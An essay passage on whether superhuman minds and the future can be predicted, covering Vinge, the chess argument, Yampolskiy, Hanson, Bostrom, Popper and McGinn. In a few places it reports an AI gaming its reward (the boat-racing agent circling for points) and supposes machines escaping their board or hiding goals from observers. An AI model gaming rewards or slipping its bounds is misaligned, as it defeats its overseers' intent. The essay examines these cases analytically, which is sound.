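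A popular argument is that people in 1800 could not have imagined 1900, and people in 1900 could not have imagined 2000, so we can't imagine 2100. This argument does not rely on any scoring of past predictions. It is itself a trend extrapolation, because it assumes that the future will keep surprising people as it has in the past.

The argument that the future is unimaginable has a mostly true premise and a reasonable conclusion if "imagine" means predict, but the premise is shakier if it means conceive of. In December 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal* published John Elfreth Watkins's predictions for the next hundred years. He expected that a husband in the middle of the Atlantic would be able to talk by wireless telephone to his wife in Chicago, and that photographs would be sent by wire from any distance. He also expected the mosquito to go extinct and the alphabet to lose C, X and Q. The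 first two predictions came true, though a reader in 1900 could not have known which of the four to believe.

Murray Leinster's story "A Logic Named Joe" anticipated several uses of computers, which are often cited as something nobody foresaw. It was published in 1946, when only a handful of electronic computers existed. In the story, households own screens with keyboards, connected to a shared store of information, and use them for news, weather forecasts and video calls. One machine develops a fault and starts to answer every question anyone asks, including how to murder one's wife without being caught, which resembles a current worry about chatbots.

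These examples are remembered because they came true. Thousands of other stories from the 1940s got the future wrong, and nobody reprints them to illustrate foresight. Selection can also make people look worse at foresight than they were, since we like to quote a confident expert who declared something impossible and forget the colleagues who disagreed. Karnofsky's choice of writers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because Clarke's reputation rested partly on his 1945 proposal for communications satellites in fixed positions above the equator.

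More fundamentally, scorecards can't count developments that nobody predicted, because they only measure how many of the predictions people made came true. A futurist in 1890 could have scored 100 percent on twenty predictions without foreseeing X-rays. To measure how much was unconceived, a researcher would need to start with a list of important developments, chosen in advance, and search earlier writing for each one. Clarke's two lists are a rough attempt at this, and they suggest that the unconceived share is well above zero. Even a careful search could overstate that share, because it would miss ideas that people never wrote down or that appeared in magazines the researcher hadn't read.

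Failed searches would also show only that people *did not* think of something, but the argument is that they *could not*. There is a separate philosophical argument that nobody can predict a new idea in principle, but it doesn't rest on the historical record. The record does support reserving some probability for developments nobody has listed, which is compatible with knowing a great deal about other developments.

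People who argue that rapid change makes the future unimaginable can reply that the next few decades will bring more change than the whole of the last century, so the record of past forecasts overstates how well people will foresee what comes next. This may well be right, and it is a reason to compare forecasts by how much change they had to cover rather than how many years. But failing to predict an event doesn't mean that no one could have imagined it.

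The record gives even less support to the claim that the future will be incomprehensible. Clarke thought that Archimedes or Leonardo da Vinci would have understood a car or a helicopter fairly quickly if they could have examined one. He thought a television or a nuclear reactor would have baffled them because they lacked the ideas behind it. But teenagers, whose brains are no different from Leonardo's, now learn those ideas in a few years at school.

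## Whether people can predict a mind smarter than their own

Leonardo could have caught up with modern science by studying, but the argument from superior minds is about a gap that study might not close. Vinge encountered this problem early in his career, after publishing "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with artificially boosted intelligence. He never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same boost, and the editor John Campbell rejected his attempt at something similar. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* repeats Vinge's account of Campbell's letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

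Campbell was partly right. An author can spend a month on a remark a character makes in a second, and can choose the murderer before inventing the clues. But no author can write out a better battle plan than they could devise. Novelists get around this by keeping the plan vague and reporting that the brilliant general won. They can describe the result of superior thinking without reproducing the thinking, and forecasters can sometimes do the same.

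### The chess argument

The standard case for saying that a lesser mind can't predict a greater one uses chess:

1. If you could predict every move the world champion would make, you could play as well as the champion, by always making the move you predict.
2. You can't play as well as the champion.
3. So you can't predict every move the champion would make.

The argument is valid, and its premises are true of nearly everyone. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its programmers could not have foreseen all its moves, or they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the point to any domain too complicated for perfect play.

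A reader of that article asked whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its calculations on paper. In principle someone could, but Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions per second, so a person checking one position per second would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its search. With that much time, the person could also play as well as Deep Blue, so premise 2 would be false. The argument therefore applies only to people who must predict in a reasonable time and without a machine. Someone with a second copy of a chess program can often predict its moves by running the copy, without understanding any of them.

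A novice can often predict that a chess champion will capture an undefended queen, and can always predict a move when only one is legal. But predicting every move in a game is much harder. Someone with a 50 percent chance of predicting each move has about one chance in a trillion of predicting 40 in a row. At 90 percent per move, the chance is about 1.5 percent.

### What a novice knows about a champion

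Chess ratings show how confidently a novice can predict the result of a game against a champion whose moves she can't predict. The stronger player's odds grow tenfold for every 400 points of rating difference, so a champion rated 2,800 is roughly a 32,000-to-one favorite against a novice rated 1,000. Nobody has tested the rating formula on gaps this large, but the novice can certainly be more than 99 percent sure of losing. Against another novice, she would also find many of the moves hard to predict, and each player would be equally likely to win. As her opponents get stronger, she can predict the result more confidently even though their moves become harder to predict.

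Deep Blue's programmers didn't know where it would move, but they knew it would choose moves in order to win. Yudkowsky named this combination Vingean uncertainty. He doesn't share Vinge's strong conclusion, and the idea is partly a reply to Vinge, because it implies that people can know something about minds smarter than their own.

Arbital uses a thought experiment to show how expecting the champion to win differs from predicting the champion's moves. Suppose that before each of the champion's moves, the novice writes down how likely she thinks every legal move is. She then plays a second opponent, who picks each move at random using the probabilities she would have written down. At each turn, she has the same expectations about the next move from both opponents, but she should expect to do far better against the random player. If a tenth of her probability at each turn falls on moves that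 actually lose a piece for nothing, the random player has only a 1.5 percent chance of getting through 40 moves without such a blunder, while the champion will almost never make one.

If the champion makes a move she thought unlikely, the champion has probably seen something she missed, and she should expect to lose sooner. An unlikely move from the lottery player is probably just a bad one, which improves her chances. The most useful thing she knows about the champion is that the champion chooses moves in order to win, and a list of probabilities for the next move leaves that out.

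Her confidence about the result depends on who is playing and what they want. If two champions play each other, she can predict neither the moves nor the winner, so a world with several rival superhuman minds might be much harder to forecast than a world with one. When she plays a champion herself, a one-in-twenty chance that the champion has decided to let her win limits her confidence that she will lose to about 95 percent, however much better the champion becomes. Once the gap in ability is large, nearly all her uncertainty about the result comes from not knowing the champion's goal.

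### Unpredictable on the board, predictable off it

The same agent can be unpredictable in one domain and predictable in another. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program won't reach out and upset the board. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold in mind all its possible strategies there.

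In a simple enough domain, even a perfect player can't do anything surprising that changes the result. Anyone who knows the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. This assumes that the opponent can only mark the grid. As a counterexample, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face.

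The worry behind this silly example is reasonable. The novice can trust Deep Blue not to upset the board because it has no arm, regardless of its intelligence. Predictions based on such physical limits become less reliable as people connect machines to more of the world. Someone forecasting a superhuman mind therefore needs to know what it can act on as well as its goals.

An agent can also surprise people without being smarter than they are, as toddlers do with their parents. Yudkowsky mentions programs that do unexpected things because they search among strategies humans rarely consider, even though they are less competent overall. A list of surprising things AI has done therefore doesn't measure how far it has surpassed us.

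A stronger version of uncontainability covers strategies that people wouldn't recognize as good even if they saw them in advance. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. Running river water over the walls would make sense to that person, but a sketch of an air conditioner wouldn't, because nobody then knew the facts about gases and heat that make it work.

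This example is less discouraging than it first appears. Nobody in the eleventh century had thought of what the sketch showed, but people then could have understood it by learning the missing physics, just as Leonardo could. Even without the physics, a householder who knew that the builders were competent and wanted the house cool could have predicted that it would be cool. The more serious question is whether a superhuman mind might have ideas that no amount of teaching could convey, and the chess argument is not evidence either way.

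### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the chess argument into a formal claim about AI. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

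Like the chess argument, the proof rules out predicting all of a smarter mind's decisions, but not predicting many of them. A superintelligence that has to add two and two will presumably get four. Yampolskiy says that statistical predictions can still be better than random. He also notes that the developers of Deep Blue and of AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself to play Go and chess, could predict that their systems would try to win, and that the systems did win. He compares this to predicting what a physical process will do without tracking its atoms.

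His supporting evidence from computer science applies too widely to show anything special about superior minds. Rice's theorem, for example, says that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in some given non-trivial way. This limits what people can know about unintelligent programs as much as intelligent ones, and programmers still prove useful things about particular programs.

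Yampolskiy also cites computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to find out what some processes will do is to run them. But he reports that the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple rules, and found that some are predictable on a coarser scale even though their details are irreducible.

He suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the mind being predicted. The proof doesn't imply this rule, and the rule is doubtful. As the gap grows, the novice may be more surprised by the moves, but she is less surprised by the results.

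One part of Yampolskiy's argument applies to more than exact actions. He writes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are undesirable or unsafe because of their side effects. Chess doesn't have this problem, because the moves have no lasting effects outside the game. By contrast, if a country asks a superhuman engineer for as much hydroelectric power as possible, its citizens can be confident of getting a lot of electricity, but people who live in valleys will also want to know which ones the engineer plans to flood.

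When the steps have lasting effects, people who don't know the steps don't know part of the outcome. They can predict more of it if the goal covers the side effects. If the engineer also cares about keeping people in their homes, for example, the valleys become easier to predict. Yampolskiy notes that in hard cases people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms such as "make the world better", or may not know it precisely at all. He concludes that completely safe AI is impossible, but that people can still make AI safer because some of its behavior is predictable, which is a much more modest claim than that the future is an opaque wall.

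### Goldfish and abstract thought

The most direct debate about the wall was the 1998 exchange over Vinge's essay. The economist Robin Hanson organised it after becoming frustrated that people discussing the singularity covered too many topics to examine any of them closely. He invited 34 people to comment, according to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Thirteen did, Vinge replied to each, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people with high hopes for technology. Good and Stent were invited but didn't comment.

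In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. Vinge found it odd that these commenters mostly accepted that and objected instead to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Vinge compared people facing posthumans, humanity's superhuman successors, to goldfish facing people, and called the lesser party "permanently clueless". Hanson thought this comparison wrongly assumes a single ladder of intelligence, on which no creature can understand anything much higher up. He thought a mind's ability to understand the general nature of another mind depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and on how much it knows about minds. Goldfish fail to understand us because they apparently can't think abstractly. Humans can, so being less intelligent than posthumans would not put us in the position of goldfish.

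Hanson supported this with an argument from computing. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express almost anything, and restricted ones, which cannot. Some computer programs that are otherwise extremely stupid are general, and can handle nearly anything if someone explains it in enough detail. Hanson allowed that understanding the most capable new minds might take concepts not yet developed, but he saw little reason to think humans couldn't develop those concepts or have them explained. As an example, he cited how much people had learned about quantum computers after just a few years of serious thought.

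Hanson also pointed out that groups of people already understand and manage systems too complex for any of their members, so the limits of individuals are not limits on humanity. He expected our view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual".

This seems a good answer to the goldfish analogy. If the important difference is whether a mind is capable of abstract thought, then we already have what the goldfish lacks. Vinge could reply that there may be another such difference between us and a smarter mind, which is possible, but the goldfish analogy gives no evidence for it.

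One weakness of Hanson's answer is that understanding a mind in general terms doesn't let you predict it. A novice can understand what a champion is doing, and follow each move once it is explained, without being able to foresee the next one. Hanson's argument, which is aimed at the claim that posthumans would be incomprehensible, is therefore much weaker against the claim that they would be unpredictable.

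The other problem is that people may understand a smarter mind too late to use what they learn in their decisions. *Re: The Singularity*, the mailing-list post from the same year, agrees with Hanson but accepts this problem. Its author expects superintelligences to be bigger and faster than people but still understandable, eventually even in detail. However, the detailed understanding might be out of date when it arrives, as if an early personal-computer chip were trying to crack codes that a chip many generations newer changes every day.

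### What insects know about people

Finney (1998), a programmer who took part in the open discussion, supposed that posthumans would be to us as we are to insects. This comparison is even less flattering than Vinge's, but Finney drew a different conclusion from it. Insects don't understand people, but they may not understand anything, so he considered their instincts instead. These amount to a rough model of the world, made up of things to eat, places to rest and threats to avoid. Finney thought the fair question was whether this model works as well for humans as it does for the rest of an insect's surroundings.

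A simpler mind can often predict something about a smarter one. A butterfly flies away from large animals, including people, some of whom are trying to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived off humans for a very long time without knowing anything about human society. Finney concluded that humans might likewise be able to predict some simple things about posthumans, at a level we can understand, while their mental life remained far beyond us.

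The insect analogy supports the claim that people could predict "some simple things" about a smarter mind, but not much more. Ants cannot tell when somebody is about to build a car park on top of their nest, although this matters more to the nest than anything they can predict. Insects cope well with human behavior that has stayed the same for thousands of generations, such as swatting and leaving crumbs, but badly with new behavior. For example, a cockroach that runs from a descending shoe will walk up to poisoned bait because it looks like food.

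Insects can sometimes correct their models. Pest controllers were using sweet baits in the 1980s, and within several years some populations of German cockroaches had evolved a distaste for glucose. But this happened through large numbers of cockroaches dying, which left mostly those that disliked glucose, whereas people would want to predict posthumans on the first attempt. Unlike cockroaches, people can reason about a danger they have never met, so Hanson's point about abstract thought is also a reason to think we would do better than Finney's insects.

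### Predicting from goals

In his comment in the exchange, Bostrom proposed a way to predict much more. He argued that people will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence what it values. Its advanced technology will then let it make the world match those values. To predict what the world will look like, one must therefore work out what the people who build the superintelligence will value.

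Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. Each plausible set of values defines an end state, the world that contains as much as possible of whatever those values favor. Once events get onto one of these tracks, they run toward its end state. A superintelligence could in principle aim only to make as many park benches as possible, but he found it hard to see why anybody would build one. So the list of likely tracks might be fairly short.

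Without knowing the moves, a chess novice can predict that a much stronger player will checkmate them. Similarly, a forecaster could predict the end state of the world without knowing how a superintelligence would bring it about. Bostrom added that if several superintelligences were competing, forecasters could still use economic reasoning to predict some of their behavior.

Bostrom also thought that even someone who knew the winning value might not be able to calculate what arrangement of matter would maximize it. If the value were pleasure, for example, they might not be able to work out what the most pleasurable possible universe would look like. And people might know what such a universe contained without having any intuitive sense of living in it. In this sense, Bostrom thought, posthumans could be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish, but we could still predict a good deal about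 how they think and act.

The obvious difficulty in predicting a smarter mind is knowing its goals. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence might end up with values its makers hadn't intended, but he thought this would happen only if they made a serious mistake. That was a more natural view when programmers wrote goals into software by hand, as they did with Deep Blue. Developers now train most advanced AI systems by rewarding good performance, so they have to find out what goal a system ends up with.

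In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, which they assumed would make it race. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It kept crashing and never finished the course, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players. Someone using Bostrom's method could have predicted the high score if they knew the program was maximizing points, but would have wrongly expected it to finish the race if they relied on what its makers wanted.

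Arbital suggests, roughly, that if a system's past actions have a common result, people may guess that the result is one of its goals and expect more of it. People usually judge each other this way, and it often works. But Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2017 that behavior alone can't settle what an agent wants, because the same behavior fits many combinations of goals and abilities. A chess player who loses may be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose. To choose between these explanations, an observer has to assume something about the player's ability or motives.

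Predicting a smarter agent is even harder if the agent gains from being misjudged. A pool hustler loses the first few games on purpose, so the victim who studies those games most carefully may bet the most.

Greater ability makes the result more certain for a given goal, but it also makes small errors about the goal matter more. Suppose one head teacher wants pupils to learn and another wants them to get high marks. If they can only improve the lessons, their schools will look much the same. If they can also choose which pupils to admit and which exams to set, the schools may look very different. An observer who mistook one head teacher for the other would be nearly right in the first case and badly wrong in the second. A superhuman mind would have far more options than a head teacher, so predicting what it would do requires a more exact knowledge of its goal.

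Some predictions about a smarter mind don't require knowing its final goal. In Arbital's example, an engineer who found metal pipes and superconducting cables in a huge alien machine could infer that its builders were moving fluids and electricity efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. Nearly any large project needs energy and materials, so a forecaster might be more confident that a superhuman mind would gather them than about what it would do with them. Physical laws also rule out some possibilities, as Michael Nielsen argued in the same exchange. But these predictions give little detail about the outcome, since gathering a lot of energy is equally consistent with a world full of hospitals and a world full of park benches.

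Bostrom's method therefore gives good predictions of what a machine will do if it has a particular goal. Predicting what it will actually do requires knowing its goal, which nobody can learn from the chess argument or a growth curve. That knowledge depends on how well people can shape and check the goals of the machines they build, so in this respect the future could become more or less foreseeable, depending on how good they get at it.

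### How Vinge softened the claim

In his replies, Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that any mind with human-level thought could understand higher minds in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He still felt that the strong claim was right, and he offered some reasons. One was that higher technologies might allow styles of thinking radically different from ours, a possibility Hanson granted in his answer on the mailing list. Vinge admitted that several of his reasons depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially on an analogy with distributed systems, in which many computers work together over a network.

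Some participants preferred the word "horizon" to "singularity", and Vinge explained in a later post to the list why he didn't. To him, "horizon" suggested that the same travelers keep moving and see new things. But processes in a distributed system constantly start, merge and disappear. If some of them were as intelligent as a person, he thought, it would no longer be clear what counted as one self that lasts over time. He compared the change to a four-celled embryo becoming a child, who could be called an enhanced embryo, though that description leaves out most of what happened.

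A novice can predict a chess champion's success partly because the champion is one person who wants the same thing at move 40 as at move 1. If posthuman minds keep splitting and merging, the goals that Bostrom wanted to predict from may have no stable owner. This worry is more specific than general unknowability. Still, Vinge described the possibility clearly enough for readers to follow, so people could at least conceive of it.

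Vinge also said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view, similar to Hanson's, increasingly plausible. In this view, the conscious part of a human mind is probably a small part of the whole, and the rest supplies hunches and ideas. A superhuman mind might have the same structure on a larger scale. Vinge borrowed from Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer who described the mind as a society of simple agents. He pictured a top agent that makes decisions using what a vast number of lower agents send up. The top agent might not think much more deeply than a human, but the whole mind would be far more creative and competent. Vinge thought such a creature would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, and called the situation "fairly imaginable".

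Damien Sullivan, another commenter, noticed that this sounds like a company. He had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet Boeing builds them. Its chief executive has an ordinary human brain and relies on an enormous amount of work by others. By that standard, Sullivan argued, superhuman minds have existed for a long time. Outsiders can't design a 747, but they can predict fairly confidently that Boeing will try to sell some. The comparison is imperfect, because a company consists of people, and people are good at guessing what other people want.

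Hanson shared Bostrom's complaint that calling the future unknowable stops people thinking about it, and had asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying. Vinge replied that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that if the transition turned out to be slow, such speculation would be a matter of life and death. He attached his own scenario from 1996. In it he called the posthuman world in a sense "beyond human knowing", then described it for several paragraphs as a network of billions of nodes. Minds would combine to solve a large problem and separate afterwards, and the losers in a competition would usually survive as contributors to the next solution.

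In his reply to Nielsen, Vinge recalled suggesting that after the singularity, any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively. He accepted that Nielsen had found counterexamples. But the suggestion itself predicts results without describing methods, just as a novice can predict that a champion will win without knowing how.

Vinge continued to defend the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", which he considered still very credible. He said he took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point at which a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. In this sense, a singularity is a reason to look for a better model rather than a wall across the future that stops everybody.

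### What the milder claim still supports

Hanson found it hard to object to the new wording and argued about timing instead. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that superhuman minds might appear at some point in the next billion years, and that we would find it hard to envision their world. Vinge's radical claim was that this could happen within a few decades, and that the transformation afterwards might take only a few years. Vinge again restated his two points and said that they left the form of the posthuman world completely open. Hanson then gave up and decided that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

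Past forecasters were predicting a world that other people were making. A forecaster in 1900 knew what it is like to want a faster ship or a cure for tuberculosis, and anyone with the right training could follow how engineers and doctors later produced them. Forecasters will have less of this advantage if superhuman minds do the inventing. They should then expect to do worse than the record of past forecasts suggests and leave more room for developments that nobody has listed.

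People trying to predict a mind smarter than their own should focus on its results rather than its methods. Forecasts of its methods should lose the most accuracy, since they are like predicting a chess champion's moves. Forecasts of its results should hold up better, provided that the forecaster knows its goal and nothing of similar strength opposes it. For example, if a superhuman medical system really does aim to cure a cancer, betting that the patients will recover is more sensible than betting on which drug will do it.

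The milder claim, that the future will be less understandable than the past, does not support the original argument's final step, that the future is unimaginable. "Less understandable" implies that some of it can still be understood. The claim also leaves open how much less, so it would be true if a specialist needed ten years of study instead of five to follow a superhuman discovery, or if no specialist could follow it in a lifetime.

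Vinge's view seems to have stayed in between. Hanson later wrote an essay on the economics of a world transformed by machine intelligence. In a remark that Hanson reprinted, Vinge credited the essay with "spectacular insights" but observed that weirdness necessarily leaked into its later part. Neither man could settle how much weirdness to expect through comparisons with goldfish, because the answer depends on how well people can follow what superhuman machines do. In 1998 there was little to examine except a few game-playing programs such as Deep Blue.

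## Whether some future ideas are beyond human concepts

Nobody has a list of everything that is possible in science or technology. Chess is different because its rules fix what is possible, so even a novice who can't predict a champion's next move can list every legal one. Some future ideas are unconceived, meaning only that nobody has thought of them yet, and others may be incomprehensible even with an explanation. Philosophers have argued for both limits, and their main arguments don't depend on how fast technology is growing.

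### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that some of the future must be unconceived, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). "Historicism" was his name for the belief that history follows laws from which people can foretell its course, as Marx tried to foretell the end of capitalism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, takes the steps from Popper's preface. The core of the argument is:

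1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper went on to conclude that there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics, and that historicism therefore fails.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would outrun the food supply and cause mass starvation. His forecast failed because of what people later learned about growing food and limiting births, which he could not have known. People can also help make a forecast fail by reacting to it. Capitalists could read Marx, learn what he thought would destroy them, and change their practices in time.

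Step 2 is close to a definition, because anyone who could state next year's discovery today would already have made it. Popper found this convincing but admitted that it was not a proof. He also offered a formal argument that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results in advance. This limit applies to predicting oneself, so a teacher can still predict fairly well what her pupils will know in June, because she already knows it. The limit matters for knowledge that will be new to everybody, and it would apply to a superhuman machine's own future ideas as much as to ours.

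Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that a definition can't establish anything about the future. It compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers on an exam, because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, the definition of future knowledge doesn't show that there will be any.

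The objection is correct, so the argument needs historical evidence as well as logic. There is plenty of it, such as Arthur C. Clarke's list of discoveries that nobody had foreseen much in advance. Mises Wire accepts that unforeseen knowledge will probably keep affecting history and disputes only that Popper proved this by logic.

Step 3 is the weaker part. Knowledge can strongly influence history without influencing everything in it. Everyone who will be thirty in 2050 is already alive, so there can't be more thirty-year-olds then than there are six-year-olds now, and hardly any scientific discovery could change that. Popper himself accepted that economists, for example, can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. His argument therefore rules out a complete forecast of history, which hardly anyone offers. Forecasters still have to find out which features of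 the future depend on ideas they don't have.

### Predicting the wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre explains step 2 with an example he credits to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age tells a companion that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The companion asks what a wheel is. The first person struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that he has just invented the wheel himself, so its invention is no longer in the future.

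MacIntyre applies this argument only to radically new concepts. Jules Verne could predict flying machines because anyone familiar with birds and machines can put the two ideas together. MacIntyre also sets aside lucky guesses and prophecies, since his subject is prediction based on good reasons. He thinks the idea of predicting a radical innovation in that way makes no sense.

It is hard to say which concepts are radical enough, though. People who had moved heavy loads on rolling logs already had most of the ideas behind the wheel. If every successfully predicted concept turns out to have been a combination of old ones, the claim has no counterexamples, but it doesn't tell forecasters much. They would need a way to recognize beforehand which inventions will be radical, and MacIntyre doesn't provide one.

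MacIntyre also draws on a 1936 theorem by the logician Alonzo Church, which shows that no mechanical method can determine, for every statement in a rich enough system, whether it has a proof. He concludes that no program could pick out even some of the statements that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. But Church's theorem only rules out a method that works for *every* statement. A forecaster could do reasonably well by noticing which problems have recently yielded partial results.

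A better-known reply to the wheel example is that people can predict what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. The Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Mises Wire mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television but did not know how to build it.

Francis Bacon did this on a larger scale. A list of desirable inventions printed with his *New Atlantis* in 1627 includes pain relief, cures for diseases thought incurable, new threads for clothing and longer life. Surgeons began using ether more than two centuries later, and nylon took another ninety years. Bacon could not have described either substance. His list also includes raising storms, which nobody can do on demand, so he succeeded partly because he listed many things that people want.

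Predictions of this kind work best when people want something before it is invented, and they tend to miss side effects. Somebody in 1920 could easily have predicted a refrigerator that wouldn't poison the family if it leaked, and chemists found suitable gases in 1928. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland didn't work out until 1974 that chlorine from these gases would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A forecaster who was right about the refrigerator would not have foreseen the damage to the ozone layer, which was arguably the more important consequence.

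### What faster progress adds

MacIntyre's argument applies at any rate of technological change, so he could set his example in the Stone Age, when technology hardly changed in a lifetime. Faster growth can only increase the number of new ideas per year.

Suppose that unforeseen ideas arrive at random, and that one capable of overturning a particular forecast comes along every 20 years on average. The forecast then has a 61 percent chance of surviving for ten years. If such ideas arrive ten times as often, its chance of surviving ten years falls below 1 percent, but its chance of surviving one year is 61 percent, because one year now brings as many of these ideas on average as ten years did before.

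If the rate starts at n ideas a year and grows exponentially at rate g, the expected number of ideas in T years is:

(n/g)(e^(gT) − 1)

If new ideas start at a rate of one every 20 years and the rate doubles every ten years, about five will appear in 30 years, compared with one and a half at a constant rate. Forecasts should therefore go out of date sooner and sooner as progress accelerates, which is a real problem for people planning pensions or power stations. But a faster rate doesn't imply that any of the five ideas would be harder to think of, or to understand, than the wheel.

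Exponential growth in a technology needn't bring a growing supply of radical ideas. Chipmakers achieved decades of doublings largely by refining the transistor. Trends can also continue through inventions that nobody foresaw. Clarke counted the transistor among the unforeseen discoveries, yet Kurzweil's curve for computing passes smoothly from vacuum tubes to transistors. Someone extending that curve in 1940 would have correctly predicted cheaper computing without having the concept of a transistor.

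MacIntyre stresses that an unpredictable discovery may be fully explainable afterwards. He argues that nobody could have rationally predicted the proofs behind modern computing before Alan Turing found them in the 1930s, but students now learn them in an ordinary course. Popper's argument therefore supports the claim that parts of the future have not yet been conceived, but not that they are beyond human understanding.

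### Cognitive closure

Discussions of whether understanding itself has limits usually start with a 1989 paper by the philosopher Colin McGinn. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property of the world if that mind's ways of forming concepts can't be extended to grasp the property. A rat's mind may be closed to things that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's to things that we can. Since human minds are also biological products, McGinn thinks we should expect them to be closed to some things too.

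*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) sets out three conditions that his claim requires. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe is not cognitive closure, because any other creature in our position would face the same limit. Second, the obstacle must hold in principle, so running out of time or money doesn't count. Third, it must be complete, leaving no way to reach a true theory. The linguist Noam Chomsky makes a similar distinction, calling questions "problems" if people can solve them in principle and "mysteries" if they can't.

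McGinn's main example is how a brain produces consciousness. He believes that an ordinary scientific explanation exists and that humans will never reach it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, reviewing McGinn's work in the London Review of Books (*Too hard for our kind of mind*), summarized the diagnosis as either that we aren't smart enough or that we are smart in the wrong way. McGinn thinks the wrong way is that people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine, and that consciousness can't be broken down like this.

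Thomas Nagel gave a more general argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. They can talk and reason about many things, but they will never understand general relativity, even though it is true. He then imagined beings whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds that of these people. Those beings could correctly say that some truths are beyond us. If the beings didn't exist, the truths would still be there, and we would still be unable to conceive of them.

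Nagel makes a good case that incomprehensible truths are *possible*, but he gives no reason to think that future technology will depend on any. He also assumes that there could be minds that exceed ours as ours exceed a nine-year-old's. Daniel Dennett has made a fair objection to comparisons with animals. A monkey isn't puzzled by electrons, because it can't understand the question, whereas humans can at least ask how brains produce consciousness. Still, being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer, as when a nine-year-old asks why nothing can travel faster than light.

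If McGinn is right, incomprehensible truths are already all around us, not just in the future. They also do little to prevent prediction. An anaesthetist can predict to within about a minute when a patient will lose consciousness, though nobody can explain how the brain produces consciousness.

### The claim that humans can understand anything

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. He still agrees with Popper that we can't predict ideas no one has had yet. People in 1900, he points out, hadn't thought of nuclear power at all, so they didn't even consider it unlikely.

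Deutsch bases his argument on a discovery about computers. A simple calculating device, such as a pocket calculator, can do only the jobs its makers built it for. Once a device passes a certain threshold, it can run any program, and it differs from other such machines only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks minds have a similar threshold and humans are above it. Other minds might then think faster than ours or hold more in memory, but people can make up the difference with paper, computers and each other's help. He concludes that a mind could be faster than ours but not "strongly superhuman" in Vinge's sense.

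Damien Sullivan reached much the same view in a short essay written around 1996 in reply to Yudkowsky, which later became his comment in the 1998 exchange over Vinge's ideas. He defended it in the mailing-list post *Re: The Singularity*. A human with a pencil can follow the rules of any computer program, so, he wrote, "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." Anyone who expects a program to become intrinsically incomprehensible to us must therefore believe in something more powerful than universal computation, and he saw no reason to. His "very vague thesis" was that all undamaged humans and other thinking beings "share the same area of comprehensibility", with the one exception that we might run out of memory. This is a stronger version of Hanson's reply to Vinge's goldfish analogy, in which Hanson relied on our capacity for abstract thought.

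That exception is large. Someone who carries out one step of a program every second, eight hours a day for sixty years, completes about 630 million steps. A phone does that many in less than a second. If all eight billion people on Earth spent their lives this way, they would do about as much work as one AI chip of the mid-2020s does in an hour and a half.

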